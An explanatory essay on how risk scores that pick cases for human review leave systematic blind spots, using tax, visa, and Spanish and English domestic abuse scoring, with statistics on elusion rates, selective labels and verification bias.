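# Blind spots created when risk scores decide which cases get human oversight

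## How a risk score decides what people check

Risk-based triage uses an automated score to choose which cases a person will examine. Tax agencies, benefit offices, police forces and online platforms receive more cases than their staff can read, so software or a fixed form scores each one. Staff work through the cases with high scores, and the rest go through without review. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) traces triage to Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's military surgeon, who treated the worst wounds first instead of taking soldiers in order of arrival.

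In automated triage, nobody looks at the cases that rank low, whereas a surgeon sorting the wounded at least glances at each of them. A harmful case with a low score can therefore go unreviewed, even in an organisation with many careful reviewers.

### From arrival to queue

An organisation logs each case, such as a tax return, a visa application or a message posted online, as a record with certain fields. Software, or a clerk with a fixed form, turns those fields into a *triage score*, a number or grade used to decide whether a person reviews the case. If the score is above a *cutoff*, the case joins a queue, and eventually a person investigates it and records a verdict. If the score is below the cutoff, the case gets the default outcome, so the organisation accepts the return, issues the visa or leaves the message up. The scored cases below the cutoff form the *low-score bin*, and by default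 nobody reviews them.

Some organisations fix the score cutoff and let the queue grow or shrink. Others review the highest-scoring cases, up to the number their staff can handle. The cutoff then changes with the intake, so a case that a person would review in a quiet week might go unreviewed in a busy one.

Either way, the score depends entirely on the record. A fact that nobody entered in a field cannot affect the score, even if it would be obvious to a person who opened the file.

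The term "triage score" also has narrower technical meanings. Imai and colleagues define an ordinary risk score as a prediction of how likely a bad outcome is if nobody intervenes. They reserve "triage score" for a measure that also accounts for what would happen if somebody did. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied medical cases that either an algorithm or a doctor could grade. They estimated how likely the algorithm and the doctor were to get each case wrong, and used those estimates to send doctors the cases where their effort would help most. Both proposals address a real weakness of ranking by risk alone, since the riskiest case is not always the one where human review helps most. Most of the systems that matter for blind spots are cruder, and rank cases by how likely or serious the harm appears.

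### Three jobs a score can do

Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave applicants in the higher levels more scrutiny. A migrants' rights group and a law firm challenged the tool. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a legal study of automation in migration and asylum, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That defence is common, and judging it requires knowing which of three purposes the score serves.

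A score can determine the outcome of a case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank refused credit based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that the scoring itself counted as an automated decision because it played a "determining role". Although the bank issued the refusal, Palmiotto notes that the evidence showed it exercised no discretion.

A score can instead advise a person who sees every case. Under the EU's 2021 rules for its Visa Information System, software assesses applicants' risk, and a caseworker still processes every application by hand. American judges use the Public Safety Assessment in a similar way. It predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime if released. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Utah that gave judges the assessment in only some cases. Judges' choices between release and cash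 bail matched its recommendation in about 48% of cases when they had it and about 42% when they did not, so it influenced them somewhat. But in 46% of the cases where judges had the assessment, it recommended release and they set cash bail anyway, which shows that they were still reviewing and deciding the cases themselves.

A score can also decide whether a person sees the case at all. The EU has designed ETIAS, its travel permit for visa-exempt visitors, to work this way. Software will check each applicant against databases, a watchlist and a set of risk profiles. If nothing matches, the system will issue the permit automatically; if there is a "hit", a national office will decide by hand. ETIAS is not yet running. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August, and by October Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch before the end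 of the year unlikely. Norway's immigration directorate already works in a similar way. It automates approvals of citizenship applications and of residency applications for family immigration, and caseworkers assess the others.

This last arrangement is the only one in which a harmful case can go through with no human contact. A bad score can mislead a judge who reads every file, which is a serious problem, but the judge at least has a chance to notice. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing studies of diagnostic accuracy, makes a similar distinction between medical tests. A replacement test takes the place of an existing test, an add-on test follows the existing test to improve accuracy, and a triage test comes first and determines which patients get the existing test. If a triage test wrongly clears a patient, the patient doesn't get the better test that could have corrected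 the error.

The European Commission has treated some triage as low-risk because mistakes can be corrected later in the process. In a presentation that Palmiotto quotes, it reasoned that if a system assigned cases to the wrong officials, those officials would redirect them. That is sensible for software that assigns work to caseworkers, because an official sees every case. The reasoning fails when a low score leaves a case with no official to redirect it. In Palmiotto's hospital example, a patient in urgent need who gets a green code instead of a red one may be in real danger, even though no machine has decided on any treatment.

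A general assurance that "humans make the decisions" does not settle the matter either. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that a process can have adequate human input in general while some people receive a fully automated outcome. In a triage system, the score alone determines the outcome for everyone below the cutoff, usually the great majority, as it did for the bank's customer.

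### One million cases

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful, and has staff to review 5,000. It scores every case and sends the 5,000 highest-scoring ones to its reviewers. Those 5,000 include 700 of the harmful cases. For simplicity, suppose the reviewers recognise every harmful case they see, although real reviewers miss some.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
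| Reviewed (top 5,000 scores) | 700 | 4,300 | 5,000 |
| Not reviewed (low-score bin) | 300 | 994,700 | 995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of all harmful cases that the system sends to review, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of reviewed cases that are harmful, here 700 of 5,000, or 14%. Even a perfect score would reach a precision of just 20%, because 5,000 cases are reviewed and only 1,000 cases are harmful.

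The *elusion rate* is the share of the low-score bin that is harmful. Here it is 300 of 995,000, or about 0.03%. The term comes from legal document review, where lawyers use software to find the relevant documents in collections too large to read. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for one such product, defines it as the percentage of uncoded documents predicted to be not relevant that are actually relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2013) wrote *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* to standardize the field's vocabulary, because people were using several terms for the same thing and giving the same term different meanings.

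Recall and the elusion rate both describe the 300 missed cases, but they leave very different impressions. "We miss 30% of the harm" sounds alarming, while "99.97% of the cases we passed were harmless" sounds excellent. The second figure is high mostly because harmful cases are rare. Ranking cases at random would leave about 995 harmful cases among those passed, and the elusion rate would still be only 0.1%. The agency's rate is about 3.3 times lower than that, which is an improvement but not the near-perfection that 99.97% suggests.

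### What triage buys

The case for using the score to choose cases for review is very strong. With the score, the agency finds 700 harmful cases in its 5,000 reviews. If it chose those reviews at random, it would expect to find about 5. Finding 700 by random review would mean checking about 700,000 cases, with 140 times the staff. To be certain of finding all 1,000, the agency would have to review every case, with 200 times the staff. No agency can afford that. If the harm is urgent, using the score also lets the agency help the people in those 700 cases in time.

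Scoring also makes better use of reviewers' time. A reviewer working through the scored queue finds a harmful case in about one of every seven files, compared with one in a thousand under random selection. The agency also investigates slightly fewer harmless cases, 4,300 instead of about 4,995, which matters when review is intrusive. Palmiotto describes another Home Office tool, which sorted couples into red and green categories to detect sham marriages. A high-risk result could bring interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding. However, a score also concentrates needless investigations on harmless people who share traits it rates as high-risk, which is why the Home Office's visa tool faced a legal challenge.

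Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, worked out the same logic for medicine. Their model uses how common the disease is, the triage test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall, when the test alone decides who goes forward), its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), and the number of full tests the laboratory can run. They applied it to rapid COVID-19 tests used ahead of the slower laboratory test. When laboratory capacity was short, adding the rapid test increased the number of people tested and cases identified, and the gain was larger when its specificity was high.

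The million-case example shows why specificity matters so much. The score puts 4,300 of the 999,000 harmless cases, or 0.43%, above the cutoff. If it put 1% of them there, those 9,990 cases alone would fill the queue twice.

Using the score to exclude cases makes sense only because the agency can't review all million of them. If it could, the score could still help set the order of work, but excluding cases would only mean missing harmful ones. Few organisations can review every case, and anyone who proposes abolishing triage should explain how the 5,000 reviews would find more than 700 harmful cases without it.

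### What the 300 have in common

Random review would miss about 995 harmful cases, more than three times as many as review by score. But those misses would have no pattern, because every kind of harmful case would have the same 1-in-200 chance of reaching a person. When cases are selected by score, people are certain to see 700 of the harmful cases and none of the other 300.

The score misses those 300 harmful cases systematically. It responds to certain features of a record, perhaps a previous complaint, an unusually large sum or a particular phrase, and harmful cases with those features rise to the top. The harmful cases it misses have records that look like those of harmless cases on the features it uses. They may differ from each other in every other way (some may involve a new kind of fraud, others a victim who never reported anything before). If the agency runs the same score on the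 same records again, it will miss the same 300. If next year's cases resemble this year's, it will miss similar ones then too.

One kind of harm may go almost entirely unseen while the agency does well on average, so the average understates the loss. A person who commits that kind of harm can repeat it, and each repetition will score low for the same reason as the first. If 1 in 200 cases is reviewed at random, someone who did it a hundred times would have about a 39% chance of being reviewed at least once.

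Extra staff may not help much either. Suppose the agency doubles its capacity and reviews the 5,000 cases with the next-highest scores. If the 300 missed cases are just under the cutoff, it will catch many of them. If they are spread evenly among the unreviewed cases, it will catch one or two. A score with any predictive value will usually do better than that, but nobody has checked where the missed cases are, so we don't know how much better.

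The agency has verdicts on 5,000 cases and none on the other 995,000. Statisticians call such a record *selective labels*, meaning that the truth is known only for the cases someone chose to check. The usual way to get verdicts on the unchecked cases is a *random check*, in which a person reviews a case drawn by chance, with a known probability, whatever its score. Legal reviewers use a version called the elusion test. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* describes it as a random sample from the "discard pile", the documents that would otherwise go neither to a human reviewer nor to the other side.

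### Cases that never got a score

A harmful case that was scored but fell below the cutoff is a *score miss*. All 300 in the example are score misses. Harm can also escape review through a *coverage gap*, which consists of cases that the system never scored or logged, so no cutoff could have caught them. The two problems look the same from outside but need different remedies.

Tax enforcement illustrates the difference between a score miss and a case that is never scored. One shopkeeper files a return on time but leaves out half of the year's cash takings. The remaining figures look ordinary, so the return scores low and the tax agency accepts it, which is a score miss. Another shopkeeper owes just as much but files nothing, so there is no return to score. Even if the agency lowered its cutoff to zero, that shopkeeper would not appear in the queue.

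Coverage gaps of this sort can be large. The IRS, the US tax agency, projected that people who did not file on time accounted for $63 billion of unpaid tax in tax year 2022, or 9% of the gap between what taxpayers owed and what they paid on time. Understated tax on returns filed on time came to $539 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Gap For 2022 Estimated At $696 Billion, IRS Says*. A score could at least rank those returns, but the $539 billion doesn't measure what scores missed, because it includes returns that auditors later examined.

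An organisation can also create a coverage gap by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that a software flag meant for internal use at the AI company Anthropic stopped bioweapon filters from running on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, and also turned off the logging of flagged traffic.

An agency can catch more of the cases its score wrongly rates as low risk by improving the score, lowering the cutoff or randomly checking cases below it. None of these methods can close a coverage gap, because they only work on cases already on the agency's list. To find the shopkeeper who filed nothing, the agency has to compare that list with another, such as business registrations or bank records.

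## Harm among low-scored cases: domestic abuse scoring in Spain and England

A score can rank cases well and still leave most of the harm below the cutoff. The number of harmful cases in the low-score bin equals the size of the bin multiplied by its elusion rate, which is the share of cases in the bin that are harmful. The bin is usually so big that even a low rate means many harmful cases.

Suppose 100,000 people report threats to the police, and a score puts 10,000 of them in a high grade and 90,000 in a low one. Over the next year, 5% of people in the high grade are attacked, compared with 1% in the low grade. The ranking is good, since people in the high grade are five times as likely to be attacked, but 900 of the 1,400 victims are in the low grade.

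For the cases above a risk score's cutoff to contain half of the harm, their rate of harm must be (1 − *p*)/*p* times the rate below the cutoff, where *p* is the share of all cases above it. The rate must be 9 times as high if 10% of cases are above the cutoff, and 99 times as high if 1% are.

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that many people at small risk of a disease can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk to each younger mother is small, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall. Rose concluded that a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each person in it, which he called the *prevention paradox*. The same is true of checking low-scored cases, since almost every check would find nothing even if those cases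 included most of the harm.

This can be tested in domestic abuse policing, because police forces grade large numbers of victims and later records show who was killed or seriously injured. These systems grade each victim, unlike place-based predictive policing, which sends patrols to particular areas. They also differ from the million-case example because an officer meets everyone who makes a report, so victims with low grades get less attention afterwards, but still some.

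### How VioGén grades victims

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports a partner or former partner, an officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 yes-or-no questions about matters such as weapons, jealousy and the man's threats of suicide. The software gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the weights. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that studies the social effects of technology, lists the cutoffs for one version, whose totals ran from 0 to about 77. A total above 21.9 meant medium risk, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme. Lower totals were graded low or negligible.

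The grade largely determines how much protection a woman gets. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, women at extreme risk can get round-the-clock police surveillance. Women in the higher grades get patrols, and police track the aggressor's movements. Those in the lower grades mainly get follow-up calls. Police also reassess the higher grades sooner, and the deadlines given here are those Eticas listed in 2022. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) gives the number of women in each grade on 31 August 2026, after the ministry had abolished the negligible grade.

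| Grade | Women with active cases | Share | Next assessment due within |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Extreme | 21 | 0.02% | 72 hours |
| High | 1,157 | 1.1% | 7 days |
| Medium | 16,355 | 15.3% | 30 days |
| Low | 89,016 | 83.5% | 60 days |

Officers can raise the software's grade but not lower it, and they accept it about 95% of the time. That figure dates from a 2014 study, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that there are still no good answers about how police and courts use the tool.

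Courts can also use the grade. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month after she had gone to the police. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and protect her.

### What the 98 homicides imply

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry declined to release their risk grades, so the Times used reports from a Spanish judicial agency, which included grades for 98 of the victims. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98, or 56%, at negligible or low risk. At the time, 83% of active cases had those grades.

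If the grades were unrelated to the risk of death, about 81 of the 98 victims would have been in the lower two. The upper grades had 17% of the cases and 44% of the deaths, so their death rate was about 3.8 times that of the lower grades. VioGén therefore ranked women in the right order on average, but more than half of the deaths were still in the grades with the least protection.

The fourfold difference is only a rough estimate. The judicial reports date from 2010 to 2022, while the 83% describes a single moment in 2024. The lower grades held a larger share of active cases in earlier years, 94% in 2015 and 87% in 2021, according to Eticas. Setting the same deaths against those shares gives a ratio between 5 and 13. Police protection also makes the score look less accurate than it is, because women whom the police saved don't appear among the deaths in the upper grades. The ministry objects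 to the whole comparison because some men killed more than a year after the first assessment and some of the killers were not the partner whom the woman had reported. Those are good reasons to leave some deaths out, but only the ministry can say how many. Publishing the 247 grades with dates would largely resolve this question.

Murder is extremely rare in every grade. The ministry puts the rate at about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who have reported violence. If the 98 deaths are typical, that is roughly 1 woman in 1,300 in the upper grades and 1 in 4,900 in the lower ones. The ministry says such a rare event is difficult to predict accurately, and the separate homicide scale it added in 2019 shows this difficulty. The developers reported that the scale would flag 84% of the women whose partners later killed them, along with 40% of the others. At the real rate of murder, about 1 in 1,600 of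 the women flagged would later be killed by their partners.

The pattern probably also holds for less extreme violence. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, and about 15% of all cases involve repeat attacks. If these two grades average 11%, they account for roughly 60% of the repeat attacks.

All of this concerns women the police had scored. According to the interior ministry, partners or former partners killed 990 women between 2007 and 2024, and 743 had never been entered in VioGén because nobody had reported the abuse. That is about three times the number killed after a VioGén assessment.

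### The audit, the ministry and the new version

In 2018, Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas worked from public court records and interviews. It examined the cases of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after they had reported abuse, and found that 71 of them (56%) had no protection order. Eticas called these cases false negatives. The percentage matches the Times figure only by coincidence, because judges grant protection orders and their decisions can differ from VioGén's grades. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low grades and sees no danger in some cases with high ones.

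The audit reported that women without children received lower risk scores. Its evidence was that 6 of 21 such victims had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. The sample is small, and protection orders again reflect judges' decisions, not risk scores. Eticas also concluded that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford. It relied on an account of the system's design, which said the cutoffs were chosen partly so that the grades would fit the resources available. Capacity therefore influenced the cutoffs, but this does not show that grades fall whenever budgets do, and the share of active cases graded medium or above rose from about 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021.

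Eticas's interviews with 31 women are more useful. Over 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock. Eticas says its sample is not representative, but such problems are plausible, and they would lower scores however the answers were weighted. One woman told the Times that VioGén had repeatedly put her at low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk grade rose to extreme.

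Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who heads gender violence research at the ministry, dismissed the audit. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he told the BBC. That is a fair objection to the audit's numbers but a weak defence of VioGén, because the ministry controls the data and has seldom let academics use them. The ministry's main positive evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may well have contributed, but without a comparison group nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes in law and policing. Even if violence has fallen sharply, most of what remains could be in cases graded as lower risk.

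In January 2025 the Spanish government announced VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), it cannot label a woman as facing no risk, police have to enter more information, and some victims get personalised protection plans. Removing the "no risk" grade fixed a misleading label, but the share of cases graded as lower risk changed little. About 85% of active cases were in the lower grades just before the change, and 83.5% were in the low grade in August 2026.

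*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reported in October that the Madrid region wanted an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk. Such a small share doesn't prove that the scoring is bad, but the women in those top two grades would have to be about 90 times as likely to come to harm as everyone else to account for half of the harm. In December, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry had analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and was preparing another protocol with new risk factors, which the next government will have to launch. To show whether VioGén 2 misses fewer women than its predecessor did, the ministry would have to publish the grades of the women attacked since the change.

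### DASH, a form and an officer's grade

Most British police forces adopted a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) in 2009. An officer, rather than an algorithm, grades the case as standard, medium or high risk after asking the victim 27 questions. Guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more "yes" answers, but the officer can use professional judgement. High-risk cases go to a conference at which police and other agencies plan the victim's protection.

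Domestic abuse scoring is still a fair test of triage, because officers use the same form for each case and the resulting grade determines who gets the most help. Researchers can also test the form without the officer by putting the answers into a statistical model.

The pattern of deaths and near-deaths in England is similar to Spain's. *Predicting Serious Domestic Assaults and Murder in Dorset* (Chalkley, 2015) identified 107 victims of murder, attempted murder, manslaughter or the most serious category of assault in the English county over six years. Forty had never contacted the police about domestic abuse. Officers had already assessed the other 67, but had not graded 45 of them high risk, including 29 graded standard, the lowest level. In the same period, Dorset's officers made 12,301 high-risk assessments, and such violence followed 22 of them, or about 1 in 560. (One victim can account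 for several assessments.) Chalkley also cites an earlier study by Sara Thornton, in which 63% of previously assessed victims in Hampshire and 90% in Thames Valley had not been graded high risk.

These miss rates don't show how well the grades rank victims, because they leave out people who did not come to harm. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) includes them, using 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners recorded by a large metropolitan police force. Officers graded 3.7% of the cases high. Within a year, 5.6% of the victims suffered serious harm that led to a criminal charge, and 94.3% of those victims had received a standard or medium grade.

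The problems in that force were both the size of the bin and poor ranking. The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher grade than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The officers' grades scored 0.544. A model that used only the DASH answers scored 0.596, so removing the officers' discretion would not have helped much.

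*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in Greater Manchester. Officers graded 8.5% of calls high, but 88.8% of the calls that were followed by further violence or a sex offence within a year had a lower grade. These offences followed 11.5% of the calls graded below high (the elusion rate), compared with 11.8% of all calls, so a lower grade gave almost no information about whether violence would follow.

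Grogger and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model on the DASH answers, weighting a missed case about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. In their test data, misses fell from 1,702 to 634, but their figures imply that the model flagged about half of all calls, roughly six times as many as the officers had. When they limited the model to flagging 8.5% of calls, the same share as the officers, the elusion rate was still about 11%, which would mean perhaps 70 fewer misses than the original 1,702. Models that used two years of criminal history did better than models that used DASH, and adding the DASH answers to the criminal-history models helped only slightly.

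The most favourable evidence comes from Wales. *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025) studied Dyfed-Powys Police, which had trained its officers, given them background information during each call and had supervisors review every grade. Of 62 offenders who went on to commit potentially deadly violence, 16 (26%) had a high grade at the previous incident, compared with 5% of offenders with no further incident. The AUC was 0.67. The grade separated dangerous cases fairly well but still missed about three-quarters of them, which fits Rose's point, though the sample was small. The comparison was also easy, because it left out everyone between the one-time offenders and the most violent.

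### Different forces, different cutoffs

In 2014 the police inspectorate compared 28 forces. According to Grogger and colleagues, 10 of them graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% that way. Differences in local crime can hardly explain a gap that wide, so officers must have been using "high" for very different levels of risk.

This makes miss rates from different forces nearly impossible to compare. A force that assigned high grades at random would catch about 80% of the serious harm if it graded 80% of its cases high, and about 5% if it graded 5% high, so a recall figure means little without the share of cases graded high. Thornton attributed Thames Valley's 90% miss rate partly to its officers grading fewer cases high. Caulfield and colleagues warn that lowering the cutoff spreads the same protection over more people and could leave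 the most dangerous offenders with less supervision.

### Could protection explain the misses?

Defenders of both systems can argue that high grades look inaccurate because police protection prevents some of the predicted harm, and those cases then count as false alarms.

This argument is strong for the rarest harms. If protection prevented grave violence after 23 of Dorset's 12,301 high-risk assessments, then without protection the high grade would have contained as many of the gravest cases as the lower grades did. In Spain, 12 prevented murders would account for the uneven split among the 98 that occurred. Nobody knows whether protection prevented that many, but it seems plausible.

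The objection that protection prevented harm among high-graded victims is much weaker for more common violence. Even if every victim with a high grade in the metropolitan force would have suffered serious harm without protection, 59% of the harm would still have been among victims with lower grades. Under the same assumption, the figure for Greater Manchester is 55%. Turner and colleagues also cite a smaller study of another force, in which adding the protective measures to the models did not improve their predictions.

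In those two English police forces, most serious domestic violence comes from cases graded below the top risk level. The same is probably true of murder, but it has not been proven.

### Bad scores and short resources

In the summer of 2025 Jess Phillips, then the UK's safeguarding minister, publicly criticised DASH. The police chiefs replied in August in the NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025). They acknowledged the form's limitations when frontline officers use it and recommended a newer one, DARA, which uses open questions to reveal controlling behaviour. They added that neither form should be used alone, and that existing AI models could not yet replace the interview. Better questions could well improve the ranking, but they would not make room for more cases in the top grade.

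About a third of the serious harm was missed because too few cases got a high grade, and most of the rest because the grades were inaccurate. In the metropolitan force, 3.7% of victims got a high grade and 5.6% came to serious harm, so even perfect grading would have identified only 66% of those seriously harmed. Officers identified 5.7%. In Greater Manchester, perfect grading would have identified 72%, and officers identified 11%.

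Police can't reasonably be expected to grade every case perfectly, but they also fell short of the best ranking they could have achieved with information they had or could easily have got. Of the DASH forms that listed an abuser as having no criminal history, 52% were wrong according to the force's own records. An officer could have corrected these errors without asking the victim anything.

Other failures happen after VioGén has assigned a risk level. Lina, the woman in the BBC's report, went to the police in Benalmádena in January 2025 and was put at medium risk. That was arguably too low, but it was higher than the level given to more than four-fifths of active cases, and it entitled her to a follow-up within 30 days. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, allegedly set by her former partner. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reported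 that eight victims had restraining orders when they died, so a judge had already recognised the danger to them. A Spanish police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reported that Spain's coordinating prosecutor on violence against women considers VioGén 2 a "good" tool, while the units meant to assess victims in more depth are overloaded or don't exist yet.

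The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid, who lived near Madrid, reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said the police never interviewed them. VioGén put her at low risk. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband largely ignored it and moved in less than 500 metres away. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police wouldn't do anything because the case had a low risk score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

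## Why a triage system's own records hide its misses

Serious violence leaves a trace elsewhere, such as a criminal charge or a death, whatever grade officers gave the victim, so the English researchers could count the victims graded too low. Many organisations have no such second source. If a tax agency accepts a return that leaves out half of the year's takings, usually nothing later reveals the omission. The agency can then judge its score only by its own reviews, which cover only the cases the score picked.

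Take the agency that scored 1,000,000 cases, 1,000 of them harmful, and reviewed the 5,000 with the highest scores. Its database lists 700 harmful cases, all flagged by the score, so recall appears to be 100%, when it is actually 700 of 1,000, or 70%. If complaints then reveal 20 harmful cases among those that weren't reviewed, apparent recall falls only to 700 of 720, or 97%, which is still high and looks more believable because it includes some failures.

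The first calculation would have given 100% recall to any score that found at least one harmful case, because a harmful case counts only once a reviewer has found it, and reviewers look only at flagged cases. If the agency had ranked its cases at random, its reviewers would have found about 5 harmful ones, and its recorded recall would still have been 100%. Precision doesn't have this problem, because the agency knows whether each of the 5,000 reviewed cases was harmful, and 14% were.

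### Selective labels and verification bias

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of record using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes therefore come from people judges thought safe to release, not from a random sample of defendants. Triage records have the same gap in reverse, because reviewers learn the truth only about cases that looked dangerous.

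Medical researchers knew this problem decades earlier as *verification bias*, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983. Suppose 1,000 patients take a quick test for a disease. All 100 who test positive get the definitive test, and 60 prove to be ill. Doctors give the definitive test to only 90 of the 900 who test negative, and 9 prove to be ill. Among the patients who had both tests, the quick test detected 60 of 69 ill people, which suggests a sensitivity of 87%. But if the other 810 patients are ill at the same rate as those 90, they include about 81 more ill people, so the quick test detected only 60 of 150, or 40%.

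Scaling up the verified negatives is essentially the correction that Begg and Greenes proposed. It works if the quick test's result alone decided who got the definitive test. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the test's predictive values (the medical counterpart of precision) are also unbiased in that case, but not if doctors used other information about the patient. If the doctors picked those 90 people for looking unwell, the remaining 810 are healthier and the true sensitivity is above 40%.

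Verification bias and selective labels come from the same gap in the data. Verification bias, the medical term, is the resulting error in a test's measured accuracy. Selective labels, the machine-learning term, refers to the incomplete record itself, which can spoil a model's training as well as its evaluation. The agency is worse off than the doctors because it has not verified any negatives, so it cannot use Begg and Greenes's correction, which scales up the results from verified negatives.

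### Two worlds with the same records

In two hypothetical worlds, the agency receives a million cases, scores them and reviews the top 5,000. Its records are identical in both worlds, which differ only in what is true of the unreviewed cases.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful cases found | 700 | 700 |
| Cases not reviewed | 995,000 | 995,000 |
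| Harmful cases missed | 30 | 3,000 |
| Recall according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 96% | 19% |

The score works very well in the first world and misses four-fifths of the harm in the second. An analyst who had only the records could not tell which world the agency was in, because the records are the same in both and any calculation on them gives the same answer. This applies to a simple average, to the most advanced AI model, and to any test of a model's predictions on reviewed cases withheld from it.

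Trends over time are no more informative. If reviewers find 600 harmful cases next year instead of 700, there may be less harm, or offenders may have learned to keep their scores down. Twenty complaints don't show how many cases the system missed either, because they could be two-thirds of the misses in the first scenario or less than 1% in the second.

This argument applies only to what the records alone can show. An assumption about the unreviewed cases, or a fact from outside the records, can rule out one of the worlds, and researchers have developed several ways to do this without checking more cases. The conclusion then depends on whether the added assumption or fact is correct.

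### Reweighting the cases that people checked

Suppose a tax agency checks 1 in 10 returns from restaurants and 1 in 2 from builders. Each checked restaurant return can count as ten, and each checked builder's return as two, which gives an estimate for all returns. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It requires that every case had some chance of a check and that, among cases with similar records, the checked ones are no more or less harmful than the rest.

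In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that this second condition is rarely reasonable when people choose what to check, because they never select the cases that seem obviously fine. A fixed cutoff violates the condition completely. None of the 995,000 cases in the low-score bin had any chance of review, so no reviewed case can represent them. A model can extend the pattern it found above the cutoff to the cases below, but the records contain no evidence of whether the pattern continues there.

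De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested using experts' agreement instead. They studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. If staff would almost certainly have dismissed a call, the researchers treated that judgement as correct and trained their model on it. This may well produce a more sensible model when the experts are good, but it can't measure what they miss because it assumes that the calls they confidently dismiss are harmless.

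The first condition, that checked and unchecked cases with similar records are alike, can also fail badly. Doctors can confirm some heart disease only by threading a tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for patients they already suspect of having it. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (November 2026), Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from tested patients at one hospital to predict who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. The models did well among tested patients, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had not been tested, and compared the scores with major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, so the models ranked these patients worse than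 chance.

This happens because doctors use information the model doesn't have. A patient with a normal-looking trace usually gets the invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood result, is alarming. So among tested patients, normal traces often go with disease. A model trained on these patients can learn that a normal trace is a danger sign, which is false for untested patients.

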